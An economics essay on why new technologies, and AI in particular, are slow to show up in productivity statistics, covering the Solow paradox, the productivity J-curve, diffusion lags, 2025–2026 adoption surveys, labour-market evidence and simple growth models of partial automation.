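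In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book on manufacturing for the *New York Times*. The book argued that programmable machines had brought a revolution, but that this claim didn't require a break in productivity growth, because any break would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow called this a "cop-out". He wrote that everyone felt a revolution had happened, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. Economists have since called this the Solow paradox.

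American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.2% a year to 0.3%.

Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the usual explanations. One is that computers weren't everywhere, because they made up only a small part of the country's capital. If computers earn 1% of national income and firms have 20% more of them each year, computers add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is easy to miss. If their share of income rises to 3%, the same 20% adds 0.6 points. On this explanation there was no paradox, since a technology has to become a fairly large part of the economy before it can move national figures. Another explanation is that statisticians measure the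 output of services badly. For example, withdrawing cash at midnight is useful to a bank's customers but adds little to the bank's measured output.

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s but didn't last. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, put total factor productivity growth at 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017. If the faster growth had continued, American GDP at the end of 2017 would have been about 17%, or \$3.46 trillion, higher. Syverson (2022), in slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, found that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

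Computers did eventually speed up measured productivity growth, but only for about a decade. American factories had a similar decade of faster productivity growth in the 1920s, after electrification. A general purpose technology may therefore raise productivity in one burst without making the economy grow faster permanently.

### What firms needed besides computers

Comparisons between firms are more useful than national figures, which can't show whether computers caused the boom because too much else changed in the 1990s. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt made several such comparisons, which AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox* summarises. They found that the short-term benefits of computers were about the same as those of a normal investment, while the long-term benefits were two to eight times as large. Firms that combined computers with decentralised work, in which staff make more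 of the decisions, were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers but kept their old ways of working could end up worse off than if they had bought none.

Timothy Bresnahan, who helped introduce the idea of general purpose technologies, and Shane Greenstein used the word "co-invention" for what computer users have to work out for themselves, much as factory owners did with electric motors. A firm has to redesign procedures, retrain people and adapt its software. It usually records the cost as ordinary expenses, so no asset appears on its balance sheet. In *Beyond computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that official figures might understate the total capital associated with computers, including these invisible assets, by a factor of five or more.

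Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, used the stock market to estimate what the invisible assets were worth. Investors usually value a firm at about a dollar more for each extra dollar of ordinary equipment it owns, but an extra dollar of computers was associated with as much as \$11.80 of extra market value. Investors were presumably paying for about \$11 of training, software and reorganisation that tended to come with the computers.

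That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly \$4 to \$20. It also measures what investors thought the assets were worth, which equals what firms spent on them only if the spending was worthwhile and the share prices were right. Well-managed firms may also buy more computers, so some of the \$11 may reflect good management they would have had anyway. Even at \$4, firms would have built about three dollars' worth of other assets for every dollar of computers.

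### How the productivity J-curve works

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned this into a general account of why productivity figures are disappointing when a major technology first spreads. Their example is a firm that wants to use machine learning and sell online. Some of its staff write ordering software and teach customers to use it, so the firm makes fewer goods to sell. Official statistics record the lost output but not the new capability. A few years later the firm produces more with the same staff and equipment, and the statistics show a sudden rise in efficiency.

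Unmeasured investment, *U*, is the output a firm gives up in a year to build things that statisticians don't count, such as new procedures and skills. Unmeasured capital, *K*, is the firm's accumulated stock of these things, minus whatever has become obsolete. Each unit of *K* yields *r* units of extra output a year, and *Y* is measured output.

Statisticians make two mistakes when they calculate growth in total factor productivity. They leave *U* out of output, so when it rises they miss some growth. They also leave *K* out of inputs, so when it rises they credit its contribution to efficiency. Putting the two together gives the correction:

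measured growth − true growth = (*r* × change in *K* − change in *U*) ÷ *Y*

A hypothetical economy produces 100 units a year with a fixed amount of labour and equipment. For five years it diverts 3 units a year into reorganisation, which builds unmeasured capital. Each unit of this capital adds 0.2 units of output a year, starting the following year, and a tenth of the stock becomes obsolete each year. After allowing for obsolescence, reorganisation earns a return of 10% a year. The last column shows the same economy if the reorganisation is useless.

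| Year | Unmeasured investment | Unmeasured capital at start of year | Measured output | Measured output if reorganisation is useless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 97.0 | 97 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 97.6 | 97 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.7 | 98.1 | 97 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.1 | 98.6 | 97 |
| 5 | 3 | 10.3 | 99.1 | 97 |
| 6 | 0 | 12.3 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.1 | 101.6 | 100 |

Because labour and equipment never change, measured productivity moves exactly as measured output does. It falls by 3% in the first year, stays below its old level for five years, and then jumps by 3.4% in the sixth because people stop reorganising and go back to making things that statisticians count. The curve is roughly J-shaped, dipping and then rising above where it started. True efficiency, which counts reorganisation as output and its results as an input, stays the same throughout.

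Brynjolfsson and colleagues also express the understatement of productivity growth as the product of three quantities that economists can estimate: the value of hidden assets per dollar of visible investment, visible investment as a share of output, and how much faster investment is growing than the stock of capital. Suppose each dollar of software comes with \$9 of hidden assets, firms spend 2% of output on software, and software spending grows 3 percentage points a year faster than the stock of software. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.03, or about 0.5 percentage points a year.

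If investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the understatement disappears, however large the hidden investment is. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a dollar of research and development is associated with two or three dollars of market value. But American firms have increased their research spending steadily for decades, so the output statisticians miss nearly cancels out the input they miss.

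### The estimates for software and hardware

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no firm-level data on computer spending, so they used the 2002 estimate and assumed that each dollar of software or hardware was associated with \$10 of market value. In the 2018 draft, correcting for software raised the level of American total factor productivity at the start of 2017 by 18.2%, and correcting for hardware raised it by 4.4%. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), gives a combined figure of 15.9% for the end of 2017.

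Software matters more because firms kept increasing their spending on it. In 2016, more than twenty years after software's J-curve began, firms were still in the first part of it. Investment in hardware had slowed, so official figures had started to overstate productivity growth slightly, by about 0.2 points that year. A J-curve can evidently last a long time when the technology keeps improving and giving firms new reasons to reorganise.

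These corrections depend heavily on the assumed \$10. At \$4, the bottom of the confidence interval, each dollar of software would come with \$3 of hidden assets instead of \$9, and the corrections would be about a third as large.

The J-curve also fails to explain the slowdown after 2004, the period people most often use it to explain. The draft gives these growth rates, with the corrected figures adjusted for research, software and hardware together.

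| Total factor productivity growth, % a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Official measure | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Corrected | 2.53 | 0.85 | 1.68 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the correction raises growth in both periods, but by more in the boom, so the slowdown gets worse. They add that the result could change if each dollar of visible investment needed more hidden investment in recent years than it did in the 1990s.

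### Whether new technologies arrive sooner

If steam took about eighty years to make much difference and electricity about forty, perhaps AI will take ten. The largest body of evidence on whether these lags are shrinking comes from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who collected historical records of technology use around the world. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted them 45 years after they were invented. Newer technologies spread faster. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

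Comin and Hobijn count a technology as adopted once it arrives in a country, so their "adoption lag" is the time from invention to arrival. The term usually means the time from invention to wide productive use, so "arrival lag" is a clearer name for what they measure. Records of a technology's first use are often missing, so they infer the arrival date from the curve of its use, which rises steeply soon after arrival and flattens later.

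Later work separates when a technology reaches a country (arrival) from how much the country then uses it (intensity). Compared with the leader's, a country's usage curve is further to the right if the technology arrived later and lower if the country uses it less. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones on arrival but falling further behind on intensity.

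Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization. The average arrival lag was 41 years.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average arrival lag (years) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 117 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
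| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Arrival lags have fallen sharply, and the trend seems to continue with AI. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's traffic to generative AI at launch but about 25% a month later. The arrival lag is close to zero for a service that anyone with a browser can open.

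But a technology can arrive quickly without being used heavily. The internet reached countries after six years on average, yet by Fink and colleagues' measure poorer countries used it less than half as intensively as rich ones. They find the opposite for mobile networks, with poorer countries at 135% of rich countries' intensity for 4G. But the 4G figures count everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The evidence that countries are now converging in how much they use new technologies comes only from 2G, 3G and 4G, so it mostly reflects where companies have built masts.

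Arrival lags are also a poor guide to the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. American factories, for example, had electric motors long before their productivity surged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues place Solow's remark roughly two decades into the era of information technology, which puts computing's delay before the 1995 acceleration at a little under thirty years. That is shorter than for steam or electricity, so the delay before productivity gains may be shrinking too. But the decline is based on three cases, and different starting dates could change it by a decade or more.

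### Whether past successes are a fair sample

Fink and colleagues, following Comin and Mestieri, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. This leaves out technologies that failed and makes lags look shorter for recent inventions. A technology invented in 2009 that will take thirty years to reach most countries can't be in the sample yet, while 4G, which took two years, can. The same table made in 2000 would have left out electric cars, so its recent end would also have been missing a slow technology.

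The choice of invention dates has the same effect. Fink and colleagues date 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launch, but solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs and electric cars from a General Motors prototype. Part of the gap between two years and 56 is therefore the time engineers spent turning a laboratory device into a product. The choice matters just as much for AI, which could be dated from the Dartmouth conference in 1956 or from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

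Many of the estimates are also unusable. Only 57% of the country and technology pairs gave a precise and plausible result, and for 2G only 23 out of 110 did. (Fink and colleagues call a result implausible if the technology arrived more than ten years before its invention.) In their fitted trends, arrival lags fall by 0.7% for each later year of invention in rich countries and by 1.2% in poorer ones. If extended, the two lines cross at about 1980, and poorer countries would get technologies invented after that before rich countries do. The trends describe the past two centuries reasonably well, but they are not a sound basis for forecasting AI.

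Using steam, electricity and computing as precedents raises a similar problem, because people pick them for having succeeded. If twenty technologies attract heavy investment and disappoint for fifteen years, and five then transform the economy, a historian who studies only those five will find early disappointment every time and may conclude that it is a normal stage on the way to success. But an investor who decided in year fifteen to keep waiting on one of the twenty would have had only a one in four chance of being right.

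Defenders of the comparison can answer that they are asking how long a transformation takes if it happens, so successes are the right sample. This is fair, but they then have very few cases and no way to show that AI will be another. The cases are better evidence about why transformations are delayed. In both factories and offices, people gained most when they changed how they worked, and learning how took them a long time. How long that will take with AI depends on factors that vary by technology. Fink and colleagues find that differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in arrival lags, twice as much as differences between countries.

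### Telling a J-curve from a technology that doesn't pay

The J-curve is open to the complaint that Solow made in 1987. It lets people treat rising productivity as evidence that the technology is working and falling productivity as evidence that firms are investing in ways statisticians can't see. In the table above, the first-year figures are the same whether the reorganisation is valuable or worthless.

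Brynjolfsson and colleagues came close to this reasoning in their draft. American GDP grew about 0.55 points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. They calculated that AI could account for a loss of that size in 2017 if firms had made \$107 billion of hidden investment, or 2.7 to 4.1 times what they visibly spent on AI. They called this "not implausible", given the estimates for computers. But they doubted that AI explained much of the slowdown in earlier years, when firms spent far less on it.

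The formula limits how long unmeasured investment can explain weak productivity growth. The effect on measured growth depends on the change in that investment, so a steady \$107 billion a year would reduce growth only once. To reduce it by the same amount the next year, firms would have to add another \$107 billion. Keeping measured growth half a point too low for ten years would require unmeasured investment to climb to at least 5% of GDP, and in practice more, because the earlier investments would start to pay off. Millions of people would then be training, redesigning procedures and running trials at work, and a survey of employers could estimate how many. If productivity is weak and firms report little of this work, the J-curve is the wrong explanation.

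A second test is to follow firms over time. In the example, useful reorganisation has lifted measured output from 97.0 to 99.1 by the fifth year, while useless reorganisation leaves it at 97. If the reorganisation is useful, firms that started early and changed their procedures should be pulling ahead of similar firms that started late, even while the national average is poor. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's finding that the benefits of computers grew over time is evidence of this kind. The comparison works best if something close to chance decides who starts first, as when a company introduces a tool in some branches before others. Otherwise, good managers may both adopt early and do well for other reasons.

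A rebound in productivity is weaker evidence of a technology's benefits than it seems. In the example, measured output jumps by about 3% in year 6 even if the reorganisation achieved nothing, because staff have gone back to their normal work. To show a benefit, output per unit of labour and equipment must end up higher than it would have been without the technology.

Share prices are the least reliable guide to firms' hidden assets during a boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use them to estimate these assets, assuming that investors value firms correctly. When they repeated their calculation for research spending year by year, the estimates rose and fell with the stock market as a whole. If investors are too excited about a technology, the estimates for firms that own it will be too high, then drop when share prices fall.

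## How far AI had spread by late 2026, and what it had changed

By late 2026 most American adults used generative AI, but it had changed national output and employment very little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly, though most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June, when effects on jobs and national productivity seemed small, but they think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

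Good surveys can support both the claim that AI is spreading at record speed and the claim that hardly anyone relies on it, because the surveys measure different things. Access means that a person could use AI, for example because their employer pays for it. Any use means that they used it at least once in a given period. Intensity is how much of their work they do with it. Reorganised work means that a firm has changed its procedures, training or staffing because of AI. Most of the gains from electric motors came only when firms reorganised work around them.

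Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys from the last two months of 2025.

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---:|
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers who used it for their job every day of the previous week | 12% |

The figure for firms is so low mainly because most firms are tiny. Only 0.9% of American firms have at least 250 staff, but those firms employ 56% of the workforce and are the most likely to use AI. The 78% also comes from senior executives, who may feel some pressure to say they use AI. Allen treats that figure as an upper limit on access at work, since a firm can adopt AI without giving it to everyone.

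### Any use has spread very fast

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks up to 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes. The Bureau originally asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", then widened the question to any business function in November 2025. The new wording immediately nearly doubled the share saying yes, so figures from before and after the change can't be read as a single trend.

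Under the wider question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Growth sped up during the year, from 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to early May to 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that the share among firms with at least 250 staff averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October. Willison also noticed that the Bureau had renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. The first two surveys with the new name gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people.

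Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In late 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a government working paper reported by TechInformed. More recently they have slightly underestimated it. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the start of November, 25% were using it.

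Individuals are further ahead. Among Americans aged 18 to 64, the share using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Over the same period, the share of workers using it at work rose from a third to 45%. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) used an early version of the same household survey to compare this with older technologies. They report that 39.4% of adults used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch (the survey's current figure for that month is the 45% above). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and personal computers 20% after three. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

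The delay between a product's launch and its first use by ordinary people has shrunk. The comparison with personal computers somewhat favors AI, because using one in the early 1980s meant buying an expensive machine or working somewhere that had one, while a chatbot runs on a phone that people already own. Even when the tools are equally easy to get, some people use them more than others. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found large gaps in use between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in workers and firms explain an important part of these gaps. Use also depends closely on how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI.

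### Most people use it for little of their work

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 6.3% of all work hours involved it, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* By users' own estimates, it saved 2.2% of all work hours, or about 21 minutes per hour of use.

Executives don't use AI much either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

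AI use is also thin within jobs. The St. Louis Fed's economists asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they did with AI. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do them use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority using it, and no task exceeds 70%. Among medical secretaries, 16.8% use AI, whereas researchers' ratings of what AI can do in each job would have predicted 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably explain much of that gap, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use AI, roughly double the prediction. Workers who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, so use per worker should keep rising as people learn, even if the tools stay the same.

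AI's share of work hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in roughly a year and a half. Its log-odds rose from −3.15 to −2.70, or about 0.30 a year, which is twice as fast as the 0.147 a year for electric motors' share of factory power between 1899 and 1919. If AI's rate continued, it would assist half of all work hours by about 2035. Two survey readings are weak evidence for such a forecast, and a similar one based on the early users of electric motors would have been much too high. Still, this is the most direct comparison available, and it suggests that AI is spreading through working time faster than electricity spread through factories, but over years rather than months.

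Estimates of the time AI saves have grown more slowly recently. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of hours saved rose from 1.4% at the end of 2024 to 2.16% in early 2026, then to only 2.17% in the next quarter. But the survey may understate savings among the heaviest users. Respondents estimate how many more hours they would have needed without AI, and the highest answer is "more than 4", so a programmer who did a month's work in a week would count the same as somebody who saved an afternoon.

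Revenue suggests that some customers use AI very heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of \$100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By September, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about \$65 billion a year. Sales that large are hard to explain if executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, unless a minority of customers buys far more than the rest. Software companies are the most likely heavy buyers, because they can run agents for hours unattended. Surveys of the typical firm or worker would mostly miss such heavy use.

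### Few firms have reorganised

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its survey. About 117,000 businesses replied, roughly 10% of those it asked. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 64% of the firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it. Another 15% had trained staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired somebody with AI skills. Since about 18% of all firms were using AI, fewer than 3% of American firms had built a new workflow around it.

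*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) studied the same answers and found that 57% of the firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. Production was among the functions where firms used it least.

This is the strongest evidence for slow diffusion. Most of these firms are still at the stage the Taftville mill had reached with its first motor. The answers also weaken the J-curve explanation for low productivity, which is that firms are investing heavily in reorganisation that statisticians don't count. If firms were doing this on a large scale, many more of them would be training people and building new workflows.

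However, the answers are nearly a year old and came before models such as GPT-6 Astra could operate ordinary software by themselves. A small group of firms already showed signs of deeper change. Among firms where AI had taken over some employees' tasks, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. But that group is only about a tenth of the firms using AI, so 7.1% of it is far below 1% of all firms.

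### Building data centres and using AI are separate boosts

AI can raise GDP when companies spend money building data centres or when people who use AI produce more. News reports often fail to distinguish between the two.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how much building data centres has added to GDP. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them had reached about \$840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP. Adding the effect of the stock market boom, which made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%.

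A year earlier, one of Furman's own calculations had suggested a much larger effect. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported that the American economy would hardly have grown in early 2025 without data centres and information technology. That calculation simply subtracted the spending. The newer estimate compares what happened with what would have happened without the boom, so it accounts for imports and for the higher interest rates that the boom caused, which discourage other investment such as housing.

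Neither calculation measures any benefit from using AI. Building a railway also raises GDP before the line carries any freight, whether or not anyone ever uses it. Furman sees signs of a small productivity gain from using AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

### Little sign yet in national productivity

American labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which is fast by recent standards. But firms can raise output per hour by working their existing staff and equipment harder. The San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for this, grew by only 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Carollo and colleagues add that most of the recent pickup seems to have started before generative AI spread.

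If AI were behind the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that can use AI most. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compared sectors by their exposure to AI. Productivity did grow faster in the most exposed sectors, such as finance and information, but the gap was fairly steady, with no clear sign of widening.

aleximas disagreed in March 2026, arguing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised national figures did show signs of gains from AI. Furman takes a middle position, estimating that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019 (quoted in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Furman guesses that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to gain substantially from AI, while most have not really started and some have become less productive for now because they pay people to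 experiment with it.

Half a point is about a quarter of the 2.2% of working time that people say AI saves them. Both numbers are rough, but one would expect a gap in that direction, because people may overestimate the time they save or spend it on something that adds nothing to output. Bottlenecks also reduce the gain. If writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to release a feature, halving the coding time shortens the whole process by only 10%. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of American executives, whose measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. The measured gains seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs.

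### Jobs: who gets hired may change before the total does

Employers report almost no effect on total employment. In the Census supplement, 2.3% said AI had increased their number of staff over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expect AI to lower employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%.

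Totals like these could hide a change in who gets hired. The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In the first version of the paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to people of the same age in less exposed work. That estimate controls for shocks that hit a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in a similar way.

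Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had hardly any effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were already common in these jobs, and users reported saving about 3% of their time. But when Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and hours changed after the tools arrived, they found no significant difference between workers who had adopted chatbots and those who had not. The first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

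Both studies could be right. The Danish one mainly follows people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss graduates who never got one, and its data end in 2024. Soto and colleagues cite other early evidence that AI affects young Americans through slower hiring rather than layoffs, which fits the payroll data.

The timing of the American decline is harder to explain. The payroll study measures it from late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared, and in September 2023 only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce anything. So few users seem unlikely to have caused much of the early fall. Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. By 2025 hiring was weak everywhere. Barr (2026) noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that American job creation had been near zero over the year.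 A hiring freeze hurts first-time job seekers more than people who already have jobs. AI probably accounts for part of the fall, and for more of the later decline than the early decline. Carollo and colleagues reached a similar view in mid-2026, when they found some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

The small overall effect is reassuring only while firms make limited use of AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and spending more on adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report cutting jobs because of it. After accounting for these differences, they found no such link for letting staff use AI for individual tasks. This is a correlation, and a firm that planned to shrink might adopt AI for that reason. But it suggests that today's employment figures are a poor guide to what will happen when more firms reorganise around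 AI.

### Where forecasters expected too little

In October 2026 Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts about AI and concluded that almost everyone had been too cautious. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting political events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

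Forecasters were most wrong about what AI can do. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but they had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and their median answer was about 2054.

Forecasters also underestimated some measures of adoption. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of \$90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario had the leading company earning \$38 billion a year in September 2026, below Anthropic's \$65 billion. On most other measures, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred.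 In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this to 75%.

The capability results barely weaken the slow view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI improves rapidly. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right not to expect large changes in GDP or employment yet. The figures on revenue and assisted work are harder to reconcile with the slow view, since they measure adoption, which ran ahead of what informed people expected. There is no sign that firms have reorganised work faster than expected, and productivity growth and employment have barely responded. On the evidence so far, AI has reached people without the historical delay and has shortened the delay before they use it for much of their work, but it has not visibly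 shortened the time firms take to reorganise.

That last delay seems most likely to shrink in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), the engineer who did most of that work put the AI bill at about \$120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

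These are a handful of successes at companies that know AI unusually well, and rewriting software suits AI because the old program already defines what the new one should do, so engineers can check the new program against the old one. But if AI can also replace the old software of hospitals and banks in weeks, it would remove one of the obstacles to changing how they work, though a hospital would still have to move its patients' records and retrain its staff.

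## How much growth partial automation can produce

Economists can agree about how capable AI is and still disagree widely about growth. Forecasts range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to economic growth of 30% a year or more. Two fairly simple calculations explain much of the gap. One multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the savings it brings there. The other shows how much the work AI can't do limits the gains from automating the rest.

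### Multiplying the share by the saving

If a firm spends 5% of its budget on legal work and AI makes that work 20% cheaper, the firm's total costs fall by 1%. Hulten's theorem gives a similar result for a whole economy, where the gain in total factor productivity is roughly the sum of each task's share of spending times the saving on that task.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the theorem in 2024 to forecast AI's effect over ten years. He estimated that AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of the economy's tasks and cut their cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

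| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but multiplying four higher numbers makes the result ten times as large.

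Acemoglu's 20% estimate now looks too low, given how many kinds of task people already use AI for. The 6.3% of American work hours that involve AI is also above his 4.6%, though his figure is a share of GDP rather than hours.

Acemoglu's estimate of the savings, 27% of the cost of a task, has held up better. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use evidence from trials and leading firms to put the present saving at between 26% and 36%. An estimate based on conversations with Claude implies a saving of about 80%, but Korinek and colleagues use the much lower range.

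It is still unclear how much AI will be used for the work it could do. Korinek and colleagues cautiously estimate that AI affected 14% of work in mid-2026, and that people used it in about a tenth of those cases. Combined with their other inputs, these figures imply a productivity gain of about 0.3% so far. That is nearly half the total gain Acemoglu forecast for a decade that still has eight years left, so his forecast seems too low unless adoption stalls. Aghion and Bunel's forecast is still a guess about how far adoption will go.

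### Why the remaining tasks limit output

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes. When AI makes a large part of the economy nearly free, the effect on growth depends on how easily people can replace expensive things with cheap ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another if the elasticity is above one, but below one the shortage limits total output, as when a restaurant has unlimited ingredients but only one cook.

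Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks and the elasticity is below one. With an elasticity of one half and equally important tasks, their formula becomes simple:

total output = 1 ÷ average of (1 ÷ output of each task)

Suppose total output equals 1 divided by the average of 1/output across all tasks. If every task starts with an output of 1, total output is also 1. If AI then makes the output of half the tasks unlimited, 1/output for those tasks falls to zero, the average falls to 0.5, and total output doubles. This assumes that people put the same effort into each remaining task as before. If everyone whose work AI took over moves to the remaining tasks, the output of each one doubles, the average falls to 0.25, and total output quadruples.

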